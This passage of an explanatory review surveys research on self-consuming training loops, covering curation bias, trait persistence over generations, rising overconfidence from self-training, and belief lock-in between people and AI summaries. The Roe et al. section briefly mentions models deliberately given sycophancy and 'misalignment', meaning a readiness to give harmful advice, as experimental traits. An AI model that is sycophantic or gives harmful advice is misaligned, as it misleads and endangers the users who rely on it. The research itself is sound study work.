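| Half original text, half latest curated output | 19%, nearly constant |

Accumulation only slows the growth here, because the errors all go in the same direction. Including a fixed proportion of original text stops the growth, but only after the claim's share has almost doubled. The original text can't bring the share below 10%, because it contains the claim too. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound for such mixtures that holds when the curated part is small enough. With four candidates per pick and one part curated output to four parts original text, the bound implies that no output can ever become more than four times as probable as it was originally.

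They also tested the theory on small pictures from ten classes, such as planes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500, chosen by a separate classifier. When the reward was the probability of "plane", the model ended up generating only planes, as expected. In a second experiment, the reward was the highest probability the classifier gave to any class, so no class had an explicit advantage. The proportions of the classes still grew more unequal over time, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When one third of the training pictures were curated and the rest were real, the proportions stayed nearly even, and the average reward still rose for a while before levelling off.

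### Seven traits over many generations

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when language models repeatedly train on their predecessors' output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave a first model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, or misalignment (here, a readiness to give harmful advice). Each later model trained on text written by the one before it. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a chain of models as amplifying the trait if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

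In two of their three settings, every generation started again from the original model, so only the text carried the trait forward. When the text was answers to users' questions, traits mostly faded or stayed level. One trait, superstitious optimism, grew in a setup with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. With larger amounts of text, another trait, bliss, stayed about as strong for at least 20 cycles. When the text was free-form documents, the researchers found 12 cases of amplification in 270 runs (about 4%). Ordinary variation between cycles may have produced a few of these, because they compared the highest later score with the first one.

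Amplification also tended to degrade the text. The superstitiously optimistic model eventually reached nearly the highest possible score, but its answers were mostly lucky emojis. Coherence scores also fell in the other examples from these two settings. A developer would probably notice such a model and stop using it, which limits how far this kind of growth could go.

In the third setting, traits such as optimism and bliss grew reliably from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme, and often with less damage to coherence. This setting used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and each cycle continued from the latest weights. When the researchers restarted every cycle from the original model instead, the growth mostly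 disappeared. This makes sense, since each cycle pushes the model away from the original, and the pushes add up only if the next cycle starts where the last one ended.

For entrenchment, the finding that traits persist matters as much as the finding that they rarely grow. A trait that lasts for 20 generations can survive repeated copying. But none of the later training text was designed to contradict it, so the experiment doesn't show that it would survive contrary evidence. Most of the seven traits are also styles or attitudes, which can't be true or false. A more informative experiment would test a specific false claim, include some accurate text in every generation and use the belief tests of Slocum and colleagues. Roe and colleagues add that their training was many orders of magnitude smaller than the initial training of a large model.

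### Confidence after five rounds

A model can become more confident in a false belief without the belief itself changing. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions once each and trained on its own answers, then repeated the process with the same questions, for five rounds in all. The training used no grading or voting. After each round, the researchers gave the model 600 multiple-choice questions on other material and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options.

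At the start, the model got 57.3% of the questions right with an average confidence of 96.3%, which left little room for a rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy, and then applied the same rescaling after the fifth round. The rescaling divides the model's scores for the options by a constant called the temperature. They report the averages of three runs:

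| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

After rescaling, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. It had become overconfident while losing almost no knowledge, and the answers it was most confident in contained more mistakes. The study doesn't report confidence separately for wrong answers, but confidence probably rose for both right and wrong answers, since their ranking hardly changed. Confidence also rose on questions the model hadn't trained on.

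Training on one's own output need not have this effect. If a model gives an answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and trains on exact samples of its answers, the average change to its weights is proportional to

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. An answer with a probability of 70% comes up in 70% of the samples, so on average training neither strengthens nor weakens it. A false answer then persists at its old level of confidence.

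The standard loop departed from this ideal in two ways. It trained on every answer twice, which pulls the model towards the particular answers it happened to give. It also used a common sampling method that drops unlikely words. With the setting used here, if one word has at least a 95% chance of coming next, the model always picks it. This applied to 73% of the words at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the method removed more of the model's uncertainty as the model became more confident.

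Sumit and colleagues tracked the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about its next word. In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. It stayed level when they trained on each answer only once and sampled exactly, though they did only one run of this version. Training on each answer twice accounted for most of the fall.

Some remedies for collapse had side effects on confidence. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct reference answers left it underconfident by 19 points and didn't raise its accuracy. In another version, the model trained only on the half of its answers it was most confident about. It became overconfident by 4.6 points, compared with 0.3 points of underconfidence when it trained on a random half. This is the most direct test here of a model using its own confidence to select its evidence, but it was run only once.

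The researchers could undo most of the overall rise in confidence without labels by choosing a new temperature that restored the model's original average uncertainty. This lowers the model's confidence in true and false answers alike, but it doesn't correct the false ones. The researchers also compared remedies on only one small model.

### When the loop runs through people

The loop can also run through people, who read a chatbot's answers, change their minds, and then write the text and give the ratings that the next version learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' theory to people whose preferences change with the model, and lists drifting preferences and loss of variety among the risks.

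In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask when such a loop leaves a whole population with a false belief. In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements that are noisy but right on average. The system collects everybody's current belief and multiplies the weight of each by a trust factor $\lambda_1$. The people then combine the system's summary with their own measurements, giving it a trust factor $\lambda_2$. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs.

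On each trip from the people to the system and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the echo of each measurement dies away and everyone converges on the truth. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

the echo grows, and the probability of converging on the truth is zero. For 100 people and one system, it is enough that both trust factors exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

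Suppose the product is 1.1. Each measurement then counts 10% more than one taken a round trip later. The measurements from the first ten round trips keep about 61% of the total weight, however many come later. The group's stated certainty grows by about 10% per round trip, even though new measurements arrive at a constant rate.

The final error may still be tiny, because "false" in the theorem means only that the group doesn't arrive at the exact truth. If the 100 people make independent errors, the errors in the early measurements largely cancel out, and the group typically misses the truth by about 1.5% of the standard deviation of a single measurement. The loop becomes dangerous when the early measurements share an error that the later ones don't have. The later measurements could correct the estimate if people gave them equal weight, but the repeated influence of the early ones outweighs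 them. The group is also far too certain, even when its estimate is good.

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people by giving GPT-4.1-Nano opinions from a Reddit debating forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played a trusted authority that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

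Simple averaging would have kept that group near 0.5, so something else moved it. The cause may be GPT-4.1-Nano's own lean towards one side, which would have affected both the summaries and the responses because the model played everybody. The simulation shows agreement forming around an authority, but it can't show that a false belief survives correction, because the topics were matters of opinion and the simulated people never received new evidence.

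To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely they were spread across it. They concentrated on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

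They also looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change at the date of the switch would suggest that the new version was the cause. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. All six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

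Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it may be weaker still as evidence about false beliefs. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent human training text, so a kink can't show that the loop caused the change. Three dates are also too few to rule out coincidence. And a narrower range of concepts in people's questions doesn't show that people hold fewer opinions, let alone false ones. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments in which an AI company or a browser extension would vary what different users see.

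### A summary that everyone reads

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, use a different model to find out when an AI system helps a population learn and when it does harm. The four researchers, from MIT, Columbia and Dartmouth, published it as a working paper with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Everyone gets one noisy piece of information at the start and none afterwards. From then on, people repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of the people they know. The ideal result would give every original piece of information equal weight. An AI system summarises the population's beliefs, and each person gives its output some weight:

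$$p_i(t+1)=(1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+\beta_i\,a(t),$$
$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t).$$

Here $p_i$ is person $i$'s belief, $T_{ij}$ is how much attention person $i$ gives to person $j$, and $a$ is the system's output. The weight $\beta_i$ is how much person $i$ relies on the system, and $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$ counts in its training data. A high $\rho$ means the system updates slowly.

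Suppose two thirds of the population belong to a majority group and one third to a minority, and two people from the same group are four times as likely to know each other as two people from different groups. Without AI, the majority's information ends up with 75% of the influence instead of 67%, because people mostly hear it repeated by one another. Now give everyone an AI system on which they rely for a fifth of each update, with $\rho=0.5$. The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive gives these results:

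| Majority's share of the training data | Majority's final influence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 67% | 71% |
| 50% | 64% |

The system moves the population closer to the ideal of 67% in the last two cases and further from it in the first. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that training data tilted far enough towards the majority always make learning worse, and that the damage grows as the groups become more segregated. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, learning gets worse once the majority's share of the data exceeds 80%. Tilting the data towards the minority can help when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when segregation is low. When segregation is high, the two groups exchange too little information to limit the system's influence.

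They looked for training weights that improve learning over a whole range of conditions, because a developer rarely knows how segregated a population is or how much each group relies on the system. Their main result is that some such weights exist if the system updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none do if it updates faster. Slow updating helps because a very slow system preserves a summary of what people knew before it influenced them. In the example, if each group's share of the data matches its share of the population, slowing the updates by raising $\rho$ to 0.9 reduces the majority's influence from 71% to 69%. But if 90% of the data comes from the majority, slower updating raises its influence from 81% to 86%, because the preserved summary is biased.

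Acemoglu and colleagues issued their paper without peer review and did not test their model on data. The model represents each belief as a single number with no measure of confidence, so it can't show whether people become surer of a wrong answer. It also leaves out new evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' model, new evidence keeps arriving and loses its influence only when trust is high enough. In both models, the harm comes from treating a summary of earlier beliefs as fresh information.

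Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones, each trained on the group with first-hand information about one topic. The local systems improve learning on every topic, even when they update quickly. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the same training weights can't favour different groups for different topics. This advantage is partly built into the model, since each local system trains on the informed group from the start. In practice, identifying that group may be a large part of the difficulty.
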